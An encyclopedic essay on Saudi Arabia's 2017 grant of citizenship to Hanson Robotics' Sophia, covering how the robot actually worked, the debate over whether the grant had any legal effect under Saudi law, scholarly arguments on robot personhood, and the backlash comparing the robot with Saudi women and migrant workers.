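# Saudi Arabia's 2017 Grant of Citizenship to the Robot Sophia

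## The announcement in Riyadh and the robot it concerned

On 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced on stage at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had made a robot a citizen. The robot was Sophia, a talking machine with a woman's face and the best-known product of the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The Saudi government presented itself as the first to grant a robot citizenship. Some journalists took the announcement literally. Korosec (2017), in *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot*, wrote in Fortune that the kingdom had given a bot "the same status reserved for humans". Saudi officials used more modest language and never specified what the robot had received.

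The arguments that came later involve two legal terms, citizenship and legal personhood. Citizenship, or nationality, is legal membership of a state, with the rights and duties that go with it. A citizen can normally hold the state's passport and live there without a permit, and may owe it military service. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties under the law. Human beings and companies both have it. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and face a lawsuit in its own name, although it has no body or mind and is not expected to vote. Legal personhood therefore does not require being human or having most of what people mean by citizenship. Citizenship without legal personhood is harder to imagine. If citizenship consists of rights and duties, a citizen must be able to hold them, so a state that seriously meant to make a robot a citizen would also have to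 make it a legal person.

A status can be symbolic or substantive. A symbolic status, such as the key to a city, is a title or honour that changes no enforceable right or duty. A substantive status is a legal position whose rights and duties courts and officials will apply. A rough test is whether any judge, border guard or registrar would have to act differently once the status is granted.

### The conference

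The Future Investment Initiative is a conference of the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund. The 2017 meeting ran from 24 to 26 October and drew more than 2,500 delegates from 60 countries, according to *In a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* (Bhaya, 2017), a report for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. The meeting was meant to attract investors to Vision 2030, the government's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. On the opening day, the kingdom announced Neom, a $500 billion business and industrial zone in its northwest. Robots were part of the pitch from the start. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese group SoftBank and one of the project's backers, told the conference that "Robotics is what we are bringing to NEOM".

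Sophia appeared on the Wednesday, in a session on artificial intelligence and robotics. The panel included Marc Raibert of the robot maker Boston Dynamics and Ulrich Spiesshofer of the engineering group ABB, with a robot that solved a Rubik's cube, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia becomes first country to grant citizenship to a robot* (2017). Andrew Ross Sorkin, a CNBC presenter and New York Times columnist, moderated. He asked Sophia why it looked happy, and it answered that it was always happy among "smart people who also happen to be rich and powerful". It replied to a question about dangerous robots by saying that Sorkin had been "reading too much Elon Musk". It also invited anyone with an investment cheque to find it after the session, and the audience laughed and clapped.

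Sorkin then broke off for what he called "a little announcement". He told the robot he had just learned that it had "been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot". The robot thanked the kingdom, said it was "very honored and proud for this unique distinction", and called the moment historic.

### What officials said the grant was

The Ministry of Culture and Information confirmed the grant in a statement. Its Center for International Communication announced the grant on Twitter the same day and sent reporters a press release. Robotics Law Journal's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017) appears to reproduce the official wording, because it shares whole phrases with the release Bhaya quoted. In that text, Saudi Arabia "made the advanced lifelike humanoid robot a citizen". The text describes Neom a few lines later as "a very lucrative investment opportunity".

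In a tweet reported in Middle East Eye's *Did Saudi Arabia just give this robot more rights than its women?*, Saud al-Qahtani, an adviser to the royal court, called the citizenship "a symbolic gesture" to celebrate the new Neom zone. *Saudi Arabia Grants First Ever Citizenship to a Robot*, in the Saudi-owned Asharq Al-Awsat, uses a similar phrase, "a symbolic display for a progressive future at Neom". Al-Qahtani may not have meant "symbolic" in a legal sense, and a tweet does not settle a point of law. His tweet is still the clearest explanation of the grant from anyone in the Saudi government, and it concerns a real-estate and technology project, not the rights of machines.

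The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle asked the ministry what benefits the robot would receive. The ministry did not respond, according to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017), which also noted that Saudi Twitter users were already mocking the decision. Almost three years later, the kingdom had still not released a law on robot citizenship. Fernandes (2020) therefore had none to work with when reviewing Saudi laws and royal decrees for *Robot citizenship and women's rights*, a master's thesis from Lisbon.

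Neither a decree naming Sophia nor a passport for the robot has come to light. Middle East Eye reported that Sophia received a passport in Riyadh but gave no evidence. Either document may still exist, but the Saudi government wanted publicity for the grant and would probably have shown a passport to the press if it had issued one.

### How Sophia worked in 2017

David Hanson, the company's founder, is a sculptor who once worked for Disney and later earned a doctorate on the aesthetics of humanlike robots. His team first switched Sophia on in Hong Kong in February 2016 and showed it to the public a month later at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. Two weeks before the Riyadh announcement, he and Sophia took part in a meeting at the United Nations in New York. There he described Sophia as a "social" robot, meant to form relationships with people, and suggested uses in education, factories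 and rescue work (UN News, *A robot's 'father' discusses progress in artificial intelligence*, 2017).

*Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021) is the fullest account from inside the project. Thomas Riccio, a theatre professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, taught Hanson, began writing characters for his robots in 2005, and was creative director of Hanson's company from 2018 to early 2019. He knows the robot's workings first-hand but is less reliable on the events of October 2017. He was not with the company at the time, and he puts the launch of Neom on the same day as the grant, although reports from that week put the launch a day earlier.

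Three different programs could drive the robot. Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, set them out in a blog post of June 2018:

- A "timeline editor" played a script that staff had prepared in advance. They used it for speeches, and occasionally for interviews where they knew the questions beforehand.
- A chatbot picked its replies from a large stock of templates, according to the context. Now and then it took an answer from an online source or generated one with an element of chance.
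- OpenCog was a research system with a far larger ambition, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machine intelligence as broad as a human being's.

Goertzel wrote that most of Sophia's public appearances relied on the script or the chatbot. His team had tried OpenCog on the robot as early as 2016, in one case with language models trained on the novels of Philip K. Dick. OpenCog was still an experiment at the time of the Riyadh conference, and the team did not get it to run Sophia stably in real time until the first half of 2018.

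In chatbot mode, a conversation went roughly as follows. The robot recorded the speaker's voice and sent the audio to Google's servers, which returned a line of lower-case text without punctuation. The dialogue software searched that text for keywords and matched them to a reply that a human had written. Riccio compares the arrangement to a tree, in which a greeting leads to the greetings branch and the possible answers are its leaves. The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) likewise describes most of the dialogue as the product of "a simple decision tree". Markers in the reply specified facial movements, which more than 30 small motors carried out.

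The system could not handle long sentences. Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first writers, told Riccio that a sentence with three or four clauses was "not going to happen". When the software could not interpret its input, it gave a stock line. The writers had given Sophia a backstory as a newcomer only a few years old and "still learning", so audiences tended to forgive these failures. While the software searched, pre-programmed head and face movements made Sophia appear to be thinking.

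Sophia's vision worked separately from its speech. Cameras in the eyes and chest detected and followed a face, and software compared it with a small store of known faces, which held about 30 by 2019. A match could make Sophia widen its eyes and greet the person by name. The Verge also mentions emotion recognition and movements generated by deep neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most modern AI. The newer techniques were thus used mainly for vision and movement, while people mostly wrote the words. This is the chief difference between the Sophia of 2017 and present-day chatbots, whose language models generate each sentence.

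Riccio writes that 90% of Sophia's events in the early days were scripted, but audiences could easily miss this. In November 2017 the Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, reported that Sophia "is not programmed with pre-prepared answers".

### Surprise in Hong Kong

Hanson has said more than once that he did not know the grant was coming. In TahawulTech's *David Hanson*, an interview from Dubai, he said that the Saudi government had asked for Sophia to take part in the conference and that he had never visited the kingdom. "They surprised us," he said, adding that he saw the story on the news the next day and that his chief marketing officer was surprised too. Riccio agrees that the company was "caught off guard".

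This is hard to reconcile with the robot's reply on stage. According to Riccio, staff scripted and rehearsed Sophia's conference appearances precisely. A general stock of templates is unlikely to have included thanks for becoming the first robot citizen, so somebody probably loaded that line before the session or typed it during the session. The organisers could have arranged this with an operator in Riyadh without telling Hanson, but that is a guess, and he did not say in the interview who wrote the words.

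The company then had to decide whether to keep the honour. Hanson told the journalist Michał Rolecki in October 2019 that it had accepted "for the sake of diplomacy" and had then rewritten Sophia's character to speak up for women's rights and foreign workers, which he thought "a bit subversive". According to Riccio, the women on the writing team objected strongly and lobbied the company to hand the citizenship back. He says it kept the citizenship for financial reasons, because Hanson Robotics was always short of capital and Neom promised to be a very large market for robots. The two explanations are compatible. Publicity mattered because, by Riccio's figures, Sophia earned $30,000 to $50,000 for an appearance and $200,000 or more for a commercial.

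Neither Hanson nor Goertzel seems to have known why Saudi Arabia granted the citizenship. When Fernandes interviewed them in November 2019, Hanson suggested that the crown prince found it easier to raise progressive rights with a robot than with people, but said he was "just guessing". Goertzel called the grant "kinda random and not very deeply thought out".

### The dispute over its abilities

Much of the anger at the grant came from researchers who thought Hanson Robotics was already misleading the public. Earlier in 2017 Hanson had said on American television that Sophia was "basically alive". The Verge called this "grossly misleading".

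Goertzel was more careful in the same article. He said it was "not ideal" that some people believed Sophia had human-level intelligence, and he would not call any of its software AGI, but he defended the robot as advanced work in combining perception, movement and speech. He also saw a benefit in the public's mistake. He expected AGI within five to ten years, so he considered believing that it had already arrived "a smaller error than thinking we'll never get there". He also openly acknowledged that the publicity a smiling robot face brought was valuable to a start-up.

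In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, responded on Twitter to a Business Insider interview with Sophia. "This is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic," he wrote, and he suggested calling it "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI". Ghosh's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* reports Goertzel's reply that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, and that nothing at Facebook or Google was close either. He thought LeCun was treating one kind of narrow AI as real and another as fake.

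Then a tweet appeared in Sophia's name saying that the robot was "a bit hurt". The Verge's *Facebook's head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* pointed out that a human had written the tweet. LeCun replied that the robot had "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says", that it was a puppet, and that people were being deceived.

The two men largely agreed on the engineering. Goertzel himself credits the chatbot with only "a limited level of understanding". They disagreed over whether it was acceptable to let audiences believe it understood more, and Goertzel's defence on this point is weak. He made no false claim himself, but that does not answer the complaint about Hanson's "basically alive", or about a tweet that attributed hurt feelings to the machine. Hanson later told TahawulTech that "Sophia is not alive, and there are no machines that are alive yet". Riccio, who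 asks in his article whether he was complicit in a ruse, prefers to judge the robot as a work of performance art.

### After Riyadh

In November 2017, within a month of the Riyadh announcement, the United Nations Development Programme named Sophia its first Innovation Champion for Asia and the Pacific, making it the first non-human to hold a UN title. In this role, Sophia appeared at UN conferences, later including ones in Armenia and Cambodia.

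Sophia continued to perform, appearing on stage with Angela Merkel in 2018. An artwork credited to it sold for nearly $700,000 in 2021. In 2024 it gave the commencement address at D'Youville University in Buffalo, New York, as an interview with a student leader. By 2026 the design was ten years old. Hanson Robotics describes Sophia on its website as partly a "human-crafted science fiction character" and partly "real science".

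Riccio writes that before the Covid-19 pandemic, four or five Sophias were travelling the world at once, each a slightly different copy of the first. By his account, the Saudis never defined the grant, so it is unclear whether they had granted citizenship to one machine or to the character they all represented.

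## Whether the grant gave Sophia any legal status

A 1954 law, amended several times since, determines who is a Saudi citizen. It was still in force in October 2025, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Nationality Law* (2025). *Report on Citizenship Law* (Alsabeehg, 2022), a country study for the Global Citizenship Observatory (GLOBALCIT), describes four ordinary routes to citizenship. Most Saudis are citizens because their father is one. A child found in the kingdom whose parents are unknown is a citizen from birth. A foreign woman can apply after marrying a Saudi man, and other foreigners can apply for naturalisation. The King can also grant citizenship to people who do not meet the usual conditions.

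Sophia had no Saudi father or husband and was not a foundling. That leaves naturalisation and the King.

### The conditions for naturalisation

Article 9 of the law sets the conditions for granting citizenship. The Saudi Ministry of Interior's *Saudi Arabian Citizenship System*, an English version of the law and its executive regulation, lists the documents applicants must bring.

| Condition | What the applicant must show | Sophia in October 2017 |
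|---|---|---|
| Legal age | 18 years in the Islamic calendar | About 20 months since its team first switched it on |
| Residence | Entry on a valid passport, then ten continuous years on a residence permit | A visit for a conference |
| Health | A government hospital's report on mind and body | Nothing for a doctor to examine |
| Good conduct | Certificates from the local imam and the employer, and no serious criminal record | No convictions, but no imam or employer to vouch for it |
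| Needed occupation | Qualifications as a scientist, doctor, engineer or holder of a rare speciality | No qualifications, though arguably a rare speciality |
| Lawful income | A statement of assets and sources of income | No money of its own |
| Language | Fluent spoken and written Arabic | A performance in English |
| Earlier citizenship | Papers for the citizenship the applicant will renounce | None to renounce |

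Applicants must also pass a points test, scoring at least 23 out of 33, with up to 13 points for a degree, 10 for residence and 10 for Saudi relatives. A foreigner with a doctorate in medicine and ten years in the kingdom just reaches the threshold. Sophia would have scored zero. The interior minister can reject any application without giving a reason, even if the applicant has enough points, and the applications he approves still go to the King.

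Many human applicants fail these tests too, but they can often meet them later, for example by growing up or learning Arabic. Most of the conditions can't sensibly be applied to a machine, which suggests that the drafters had only human applicants in mind.

### The King's power and the missing decree

In an English text of the Saudi Council of Ministers' *Saudi Arabian Nationality Regulations*, Article 29 reserves to the King the right to grant nationality to "a person" who does not meet the conditions of Article 9. A strict reader could object that a robot is not a person, so the King may excuse a lack of Arabic or residence but not a lack of personhood. In practice, this objection would not have stopped King Salman, because in 2017 he was also prime minister and led the cabinet that makes and amends the nationality law. He could have changed the wording, or made the robot a legal person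 before making it a citizen. Alsabeehg describes the King's authority to grant and revoke citizenship as unrestricted.

It is unclear whether he used that authority. Under Article 25, a decision to grant nationality takes effect when the government publishes it in the official gazette, so an announcement at a conference is not enough. No known decree names Sophia. Alsabeehg discusses the robot alongside other royal grants, but cites only a BBC news story for the case.

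In November 2021 King Salman gave citizenship to a group of clerics, doctors and academics. The state news agency linked the decision to Vision 2030, the economic programme that the Riyadh conference also promoted, so a grant made for publicity can still be real. But the agency reported that the King had approved the 2021 grants, whereas the news of Sophia's came from a moderator and the Ministry of Culture and Information, although the nationality law puts the Ministry of Interior in charge of citizenship. A royal court adviser then called Sophia's grant "a symbolic gesture". A decree might still turn up in the gazette, but without one the better reading is that Sophia never became a citizen under Saudi law.

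### The claim of legal personhood

Wired and Wikipedia have repeated the claim that Sophia became the first robot with legal personhood. The Saudi statements that reporters quoted were about citizenship, so the claim rests on the inference that Sophia is a legal person because citizens are legal persons and Sophia is a citizen.

The first step is sound, since a citizen must be able to hold rights and duties. A state can register a ship or list a building as a monument without giving it either. The second step is weak because the grant may have been only honorary, in which case it would imply nothing about personhood. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), a survey study, conflates honorary citizenship with nationality when it describes Sophia's citizenship as "honorary" and, in the same sentence, calls Sophia the first robot to have a nationality. Honorary citizenship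 is normally a compliment that leaves the recipient's nationality unchanged.

Current Saudi civil law does not support the claim. The kingdom adopted a unified civil law only in June 2023, officially translated as *Civil Transactions Law* (2023) by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers. The law came into force that December and also covers earlier events, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia's Transition To A Unified Civil Transactions Law*. Under Article 3, a human being's legal personality begins at live birth and ends at death. Article 17 lists the other legal persons: the state, public bodies, endowments, companies, associations, and any other entity to which a legal provision grants personality. Robots are not listed, and without a special provision, a robot falls under the later articles on things and property, as a movable object that somebody owns.

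Under the same law, a company can be a legal person without being a citizen in the full sense. Article 18 gives a company its own finances, a domicile, the right to go to court and a nationality. The company has every right within the limits of the law except those "inherent to a natural person", and it needs a human representative to express its will. A Saudi company's nationality means roughly that the company belongs to the Saudi legal system.

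If the kingdom ever used the last item in Article 17 to make Sophia a legal person, the robot would likely have a nationality and be able to own property and sue, but need a human to act for it. That human would probably come from Hanson Robotics, whose interests might well conflict with those of a robot that owned itself.

### What citizenship would involve

Another way to test the grant is to ask what would follow if it were real. About a week after the announcement, in an article for The Conversation, Hussein Abbass, a professor who works on making AI systems trustworthy, went through several of the legal consequences of citizenship. He thought the decision was premature.

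Abbass first raised the problem of identity. A state grants citizenship to one individual, whom border officers can recognise by face, iris or fingerprint. He wrote that a barcode or network address could identify Sophia's hardware but not Sophia. With several Sophias on tour at once, a border guard could not have told which one was the citizen.

Abbass asked whether the robot or its manufacturer would decide how to vote on election day. People wrote most of Sophia's words in 2017, so it is fairly clear that a ballot would have given whoever prepared its script an extra vote. Sophia could not yet have stood for office either, because naturalised Saudis must wait ten years before running in municipal elections.

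A more capable machine would make voting harder to manage. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, described the problem in Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* as the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagined an artificial intelligence that awakens in the United States and demands two rights: the right to procreate, which the Supreme Court in 1942 called "one of the basic civil rights of man", and universal suffrage. The machine reproduces by splitting in two, instantly and as often as it likes, and it wants an immediate vote for every copy. If it had both rights, it could make enough copies to outnumber human voters before the polls closed.

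A legislature could count all the copies as one voter, or make each copy wait eighteen years. Either rule would avoid the absurd election, but it would give the machine a special status instead of the citizenship humans have. Calo concludes that the law's idea of a person rests on deep biological assumptions, and that accommodating artificial people would require a complete overhaul of rules and institutions. Abbass similarly feared that robot citizens would replicate until they outnumbered a nation's humans. He assumed that the copies would inherit citizenship, but that would not be automatic in Saudi Arabia, where citizenship passes mainly through the father.

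If Sophia had a legal identity separate from its maker, Abbass reasoned, it would presumably owe income tax. Saudi Arabia did not tax salaries in 2017, so Sophia might have owed nothing. But a real grant of personhood would still have forced someone to decide whether the robot or the company had earned the high fees for Sophia's appearances. It would also have raised the question of whether a company could go on owning a citizen.

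On equal protection, Abbass imagined a policeman who sees simultaneous attacks on Sophia and a woman and can stop only one, and asked whether it would be right to choose Sophia because it moves on wheels and has no skill at self-defence. Vulnerability might be a good reason to help one human victim before another, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason to save the robot and leave the woman. The example is good evidence that people do not regard Sophia as an equal citizen. It is weaker evidence about legal personhood, because a company is also a legal person, and no policeman would protect a company's warehouse before a woman.

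Abbass also asked whether Sophia could marry if it chose to. Saudi rules already restrict marriages with foreigners. The Ministry of Interior must approve them, and under its guidelines a Saudi woman may not marry a man who has no citizenship. Consent would have been a more basic obstacle, even for a registrar who took Sophia's citizenship seriously, because software that matches keywords to stock replies can output "yes" without agreeing to marry.

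If Sophia was a citizen with a right to life, it would matter whether turning it off counted as killing. Tyler Jaynes, then at Utah Valley University, argues in *Legal personhood for artificial intelligence* (2019) that cutting the power is not murder, because the machine's "personality" resumes when the power returns. He compares it to depriving a human of a single meal. He considers it more serious to alter the code that contains the machine's sense of self, which may be enough to "kill" at least that instance of it.

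By this test, routine maintenance is more dangerous to a robot than switching it off. If Sophia's earlier character had been a conscious self, Hanson Robotics might have come close to killing a Saudi citizen when it rewrote that character after Riyadh. But the character was mostly a stock of replies written by people, so the company was editing a script.

### Pagallo on agents and persons

Ugo Pagallo, a law professor at the University of Turin, thinks that much of the debate about robots confuses two kinds of legal status, which he calls legal agenthood and legal personhood (*Vital, Sophia, and Co*, 2018). Legal agenthood is a limited role, such as entering contracts for someone else. Legal personhood, as he uses the term for robots, is the full status of a person with constitutional rights.

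He argues that neither status implies the other. Under Roman law a slave was not a legal person but could still do business, often with a *peculium*, money or property that the head of the household had set aside for him. Modern law could let a robot trade on a similar fund without recognising it as a person. Conversely, small children are legal persons, although the law does not treat them as responsible traders. New Zealand has given legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which makes no decisions.

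The reasons for granting each status also differ. Agenthood is justified by efficiency, which depends on settling who pays when a machine makes a bad deal and how the other side can know that there is money behind it. Pagallo suggests public registers, compulsory insurance or a modern *peculium*. Human personhood rests on dignity, consciousness and the capacity to suffer, so software's skill at business is no evidence that it deserves the rights of a human being. Pagallo mentions Vital, a program that a Hong Kong venture capital firm appointed to its board in 2014 because of its skill at picking investments. He writes that such a role may make sense even if there is no case for Sophia's citizenship.

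The example of companies weakens this argument somewhat. They are legal persons for reasons of efficiency and have no dignity to protect, so one could argue for treating robots the same way. Pagallo answers that less drastic measures are enough, and that company personhood would give robots less than their advocates hope, since most European companies have no political rights. That is a good reason for a legislature to decline to grant robots personhood, but it does not show that robot personhood is impossible or incoherent, and Pagallo does not claim that it does. He rejects full personhood for the foreseeable future because no existing robot is conscious or able to suffer.

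Pagallo has little patience with the Saudi grant. He asks where Sophia's dignity would lie, and whether the robot can suffer "the slings and arrows of outrageous scholars". He observes that citizenship has always been open to political discretion and sometimes to "mere sovereign arbitrariness". He compares the grant to the emperor Caligula's plan, reported by the Roman historian Suetonius, to give his horse Incitatus high office. He adds that courts may one day overturn such decisions for lacking a rational basis.

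That last outcome is unlikely in Saudi Arabia, where judges have no authority to revoke citizenship. Pagallo also accepts "as a matter of fact" that Sophia became a citizen, so he criticises a grant that may never have existed in law. His distinction is still useful because it shows how little Sophia received. There is no sign that the robot gained even the limited power to sign a contract, which would have been the easier of the two to justify.

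### Jaynes on citizenship as a route to personhood

Jaynes draws nearly the opposite lesson from the grant. Most arguments for robot rights try to establish personhood first, usually by showing that a machine is conscious. He thinks this approach is stuck because nobody can define consciousness for a non-biological intelligence, which makes it a "capricious standard" for deciding who counts as a person. He sees citizenship as a way around this problem, and the title of his article calls it "the exception to the rule".

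The strongest form of the argument begins with a state's freedom to choose its citizens without settling any question about their inner lives, since it never examines human applicants for consciousness. By declaring a machine a citizen, the argument goes, the state accepts that the machine has some civil rights. Those rights mean little unless the machine can defend them in court, which requires recognition as a person before the law. The state must then either recognize the machine as a person or admit that its grant was empty. Jaynes points out that women and African slaves in the United States also gained legal rights step by step, and that being able to sue without a white male landowner representing them was crucial.

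Jaynes borrows a test for whether something holds a legal right from Christopher Stone, who asked in 1972 whether trees should have standing in court. Some public authority must be prepared to review actions that threaten the right. The holder must be able to start legal proceedings, the court must take injury to the holder into account, and any relief must benefit the holder itself. Jaynes believes advanced AI systems could meet this test once they were citizens. He drafts eight rights for them, including self-expression, life, ownership of their own components and freedom from servitude. He expects Sophia, as the first robot citizen, to become the baseline for judging later machines.

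A government could, however, admit that the grant was empty. If citizenship requires personhood and Sophia is not a person, then Sophia is not a citizen. Al-Qahtani came close to admitting this in his tweet. Jaynes states in a footnote that the King granted the citizenship, but he cites no decree. In another footnote, he concedes that Saudi Arabia has not adequately addressed which protections follow, "if any are granted at all". No public authority is prepared to review a wrong against the robot, so Sophia fails the first requirement of Stone's test.

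Sophia is also a poor baseline by Jaynes's own standard, because he wants to protect systems that can develop code beyond what their human programmers intended, not ones that mostly follow a script. His discussion of punishment also raises Calo's problem with copies. A court might imprison a machine while a backup stayed free in the cloud, and he sees no workable way to sentence both under current law. Jaynes's follow-up article, *Citizenship as the Exception to the Rule* (2021), gives more attention to a different route, in which laws protecting people with technological implants might accidentally extend to AI systems.

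His argument does have a sound premise, that a state can make almost anything a legal person. The nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that only humans have rights of their own but that the law can confer personhood on other things, and Pagallo agrees with him on this point. A legislature can also rule out personhood in advance, as Idaho and Utah have done by barring their courts from recognising AI systems as persons (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). In Saudi Arabia, the last item in Article 17 still allows such recognition, and the King could use it at any time.

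Saudi Arabia could make a robot a legal person, but that is not evidence that it did so in 2017. No proof has surfaced, such as a notice in the gazette, a national identity number, a bank account in Sophia's own name, or a Saudi court's agreement to hear a case with the robot as claimant.

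## The comparison with women and migrant workers

As Saudi Twitter users reacted to the announcement, an Arabic hashtag meaning "Robot with Saudi nationality" appeared about 30,000 times within 24 hours, according to BBC figures repeated in *Saudi Arabia Becomes First Country to Grant Citizenship to Robot* (Elouazi, 2017). A more sarcastic hashtag, "Sophia calls for dropping guardianship", drew almost 10,000 posts the next day, according to Makery's *The first robot citizen is a citizen of… Saudi Arabia*.

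The second hashtag referred to male guardianship, the Saudi rules that require women to get a male relative's consent for some decisions. One user asked how Sophia could have no guardian and no abaya, the loose robe that women had to wear in public. Another posted a picture of a robot-faced woman in a black headscarf and cloak, and joked that Sophia would look like this after a while. Moudi Aljohani, a Saudi feminist living in the United States, wondered whether the robot could leave the country without its guardian's consent. Smithsonian Magazine's *Saudi Arabia Gives Robot Citizenship* quotes a tweet from another user, who wrote, "I want to become Sophia one day and get my rights."

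Other people were angry about citizenship itself. Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi woman, had a four-year-old daughter with a Lebanese man, and the girl had only a residency card. "It hit a sore spot that a robot has citizenship and my daughter doesn't," she told Reuters, in a report The Express Tribune published as *Saudi women riled by robot with no hjiab* (2017). The journalist Murtaza Hussain tweeted that Sophia had become a citizen before migrant workers who had lived in the kingdom all their lives. Kareem Chehayeb, a Lebanese journalist, contrasted the robot with the world's millions of stateless people.

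Ali al-Ahmed, director of the Institute for Gulf Affairs, said that Saudi law does not let non-Muslims become citizens and asked whether Sophia had converted, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The conditions Alsabeehg lists do not include being Muslim, but applicants must bring the imam's certificate and state their religious sect.

### The rules in October 2017

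At the time of the grant, a Saudi woman needed permission from a male guardian, usually her father or husband, to marry, obtain a passport or travel abroad. The rights group Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain wrote that the system largely made women "legal minors". Its *Saudi Arabia Grants Citizenship to a Robot* (2017) added that women had faced arrest and death threats for dressing "immodestly".

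Some of these restrictions had already loosened. In 2015 Saudi women voted and stood in municipal elections, and the government stopped requiring a guardian's permission for them to work. The government had also announced the end of the driving ban a month before the conference, but women still could not legally drive when the conference took place.

A Saudi father passes his citizenship to his children wherever they are born. A Saudi mother does so only if the father is stateless or unknown. Reuters slightly overstated the restriction when it reported that women married to foreigners could not pass on citizenship. Under Article 8 of the nationality law, a child born in the kingdom to a Saudi mother and a foreign father can apply within a year of reaching the legal age of 18. The applicant must be a permanent resident, speak fluent Arabic and have a clean enough record. If Shaikh's daughter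 was born in the kingdom, she would have to wait more than thirteen years for a decision and could still be refused. A child born abroad has to meet the much harder conditions for ordinary foreigners.

Migrant workers lived under kafala, a sponsorship system that ties a migrant's right to live and work in a Gulf state to an employer. Employers could stop workers from changing jobs or leaving the country, and many confiscated their passports. According to Middle East Eye, Saudi Arabia had 10.2 million migrants in 2017, including second- and third-generation residents with almost no chance of citizenship.

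WGBH's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017) went further and reported that foreign workers could not become citizens however long they stayed. The law did not bar them outright, but it came close in practice. Ordinary applicants had to work in a profession the country needed, but much of the migrant population worked in construction and shops. Until 1985, someone born in the kingdom to two foreign parents could apply for citizenship at 18. The cabinet then abolished this right, explaining that the conditions were "very achievable" and that the number of eligible foreigners had grown. In 2000, the kingdom naturalised almost 4,700 people, and only 903 of them were men. Alsabeehg thinks most of the women were probably wives of Saudi citizens.

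### Did Sophia have more rights than Saudi women?

The Independent wrote that the robot "appears to already have more rights than the country's women". The argument behind this claim has roughly four premises:

- Saudi Arabia made Sophia a citizen, with the rights of other citizens.
- Sophia appeared in public with its head uncovered and without a male guardian.
- Nobody stopped or punished the robot, so it had a right to appear that way.
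- Saudi women had no such right.

If all four were true, Sophia would have had everything a Saudi woman had and something extra.

The premise about women is mostly right about dress but doubtful about guardians. The Washington Post article stated that the law forbade a woman to appear without a guardian. But the rules Smithsonian lists concern a guardian's consent to particular decisions and do not require him to accompany her on stage.

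A bigger problem is the inference that Sophia had a right to go uncovered because it went unpunished. The dress code applied to women, not to machines with women's faces. A bareheaded mannequin in a Riyadh shop window would not have had a right to go uncovered either. A right also has to be enforceable. If the organisers had put an abaya on Sophia before the session, the robot could not have objected, and no court would have heard its case.

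The claim that Sophia had the same rights as other citizens is also weak, because a symbolic grant confers no rights. Saudi women could vote in municipal elections and hold a passport, although they needed a man's permission to get one. Nothing suggests that Sophia could vote. Middle East Eye reported that the robot received a passport, and The New Arab's *Sophia the 'Saudi' robot calls for women's rights* (2017) said the crown prince presented it, but no such passport has appeared publicly.

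Fernandes concluded that the robot had "more liberties rather than more rights" than Saudi women, and that it should be presumed to have no rights until the government said otherwise. Even "liberties" overstates the robot's freedom, since Sophia went where its operators took it and mostly said what they had written. The answer to Aljohani's question is that the robot left Saudi Arabia when its operators packed it up. They could also rewrite its character or switch it off, so they had more control over it than the guardianship rules gave a father over his daughter.

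None of this undermines the jokes. The woman who wanted to become Sophia was making a point about her own rights, and that point did not depend on whether she understood the robot's rights correctly.

### Whom the state chose to honour

A better version of the complaint is about what the Saudi government chose to celebrate. It honoured a machine with the title of citizen, although the machine could not want the title or benefit from it, while withholding that title from people who had grown up in the country and badly wanted it. This complaint does not depend on Sophia having any rights, so calling the grant symbolic does not answer it.

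This version of the comparison fits migrants and the children of foreign fathers best, because they lacked the citizenship that Sophia had supposedly received without asking. Saudi women were already citizens, and their grievance was that they had fewer rights than male citizens. The robot drew attention to that inequality, but citizenship was not something the government denied to all women.

The grant could show contempt for people even though it did not make them worse off. Shaikh's daughter, for example, would have been no closer to citizenship if the organisers had cancelled the announcement.

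Hanson gave a different reply when Fernandes interviewed him in 2019. He said that if society had to respect every group of humans before considering other beings that might be sentient, it would never reach them. This is a reasonable objection to making sentient machines wait forever, but it does little to justify Sophia's citizenship, since by Hanson's own account Sophia was not alive and would have lost nothing by waiting.

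Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the complaint into a general argument against legal personhood for software. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) starts from a possible loophole in American company law described by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern. Someone sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws. This leaves the company with no human members, and the program in effect exercises the company's rights to own property, make contracts and go to court.

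The loophole has no minimum standard of intelligence. Yampolskiy points out that the program could be a few "if" statements or a random number generator. Some humans would then have fewer rights than trivial software, which he calls "a great indignity and discriminatory humiliation". He cites Sophia's citizenship as a case where this had already happened, and asks whether Saudi Arabia would allow self-driving cars on its roads before it allowed women to drive. According to a footnote added later, women could drive from 24 June 2018.

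Sophia is a poor example of the danger Yampolskiy describes, since the robot did not acquire the powers that Bayern's company would have. Ordinary companies are also a counterexample to his argument, because a Saudi company never needed a father's permission to sign a contract, yet few people would call that an insult to Saudi women. Yampolskiy could answer that companies serve human owners, whereas a program in control of an empty company serves nobody. Even so, the most direct remedy for a woman who has fewer rights than a machine is to give her more rights, since refusing personhood to the machine would not add to hers.

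### Sophia as a women's rights advocate

In December 2017, Hanson told CNBC that Sophia was "a big advocate for women's rights" and had been "reaching out" about women's rights in Saudi Arabia. IBTimes UK's *Saudi Arabia's first robot citizen Sophia is now calling for women's rights* said it was not clear how the robot had been doing this. The New Arab wrote dryly that the robot had "bravely vowed" to campaign, and noted that the crown prince had since locked up princes and businessmen in the Riyadh hotel where Sophia collected its citizenship.

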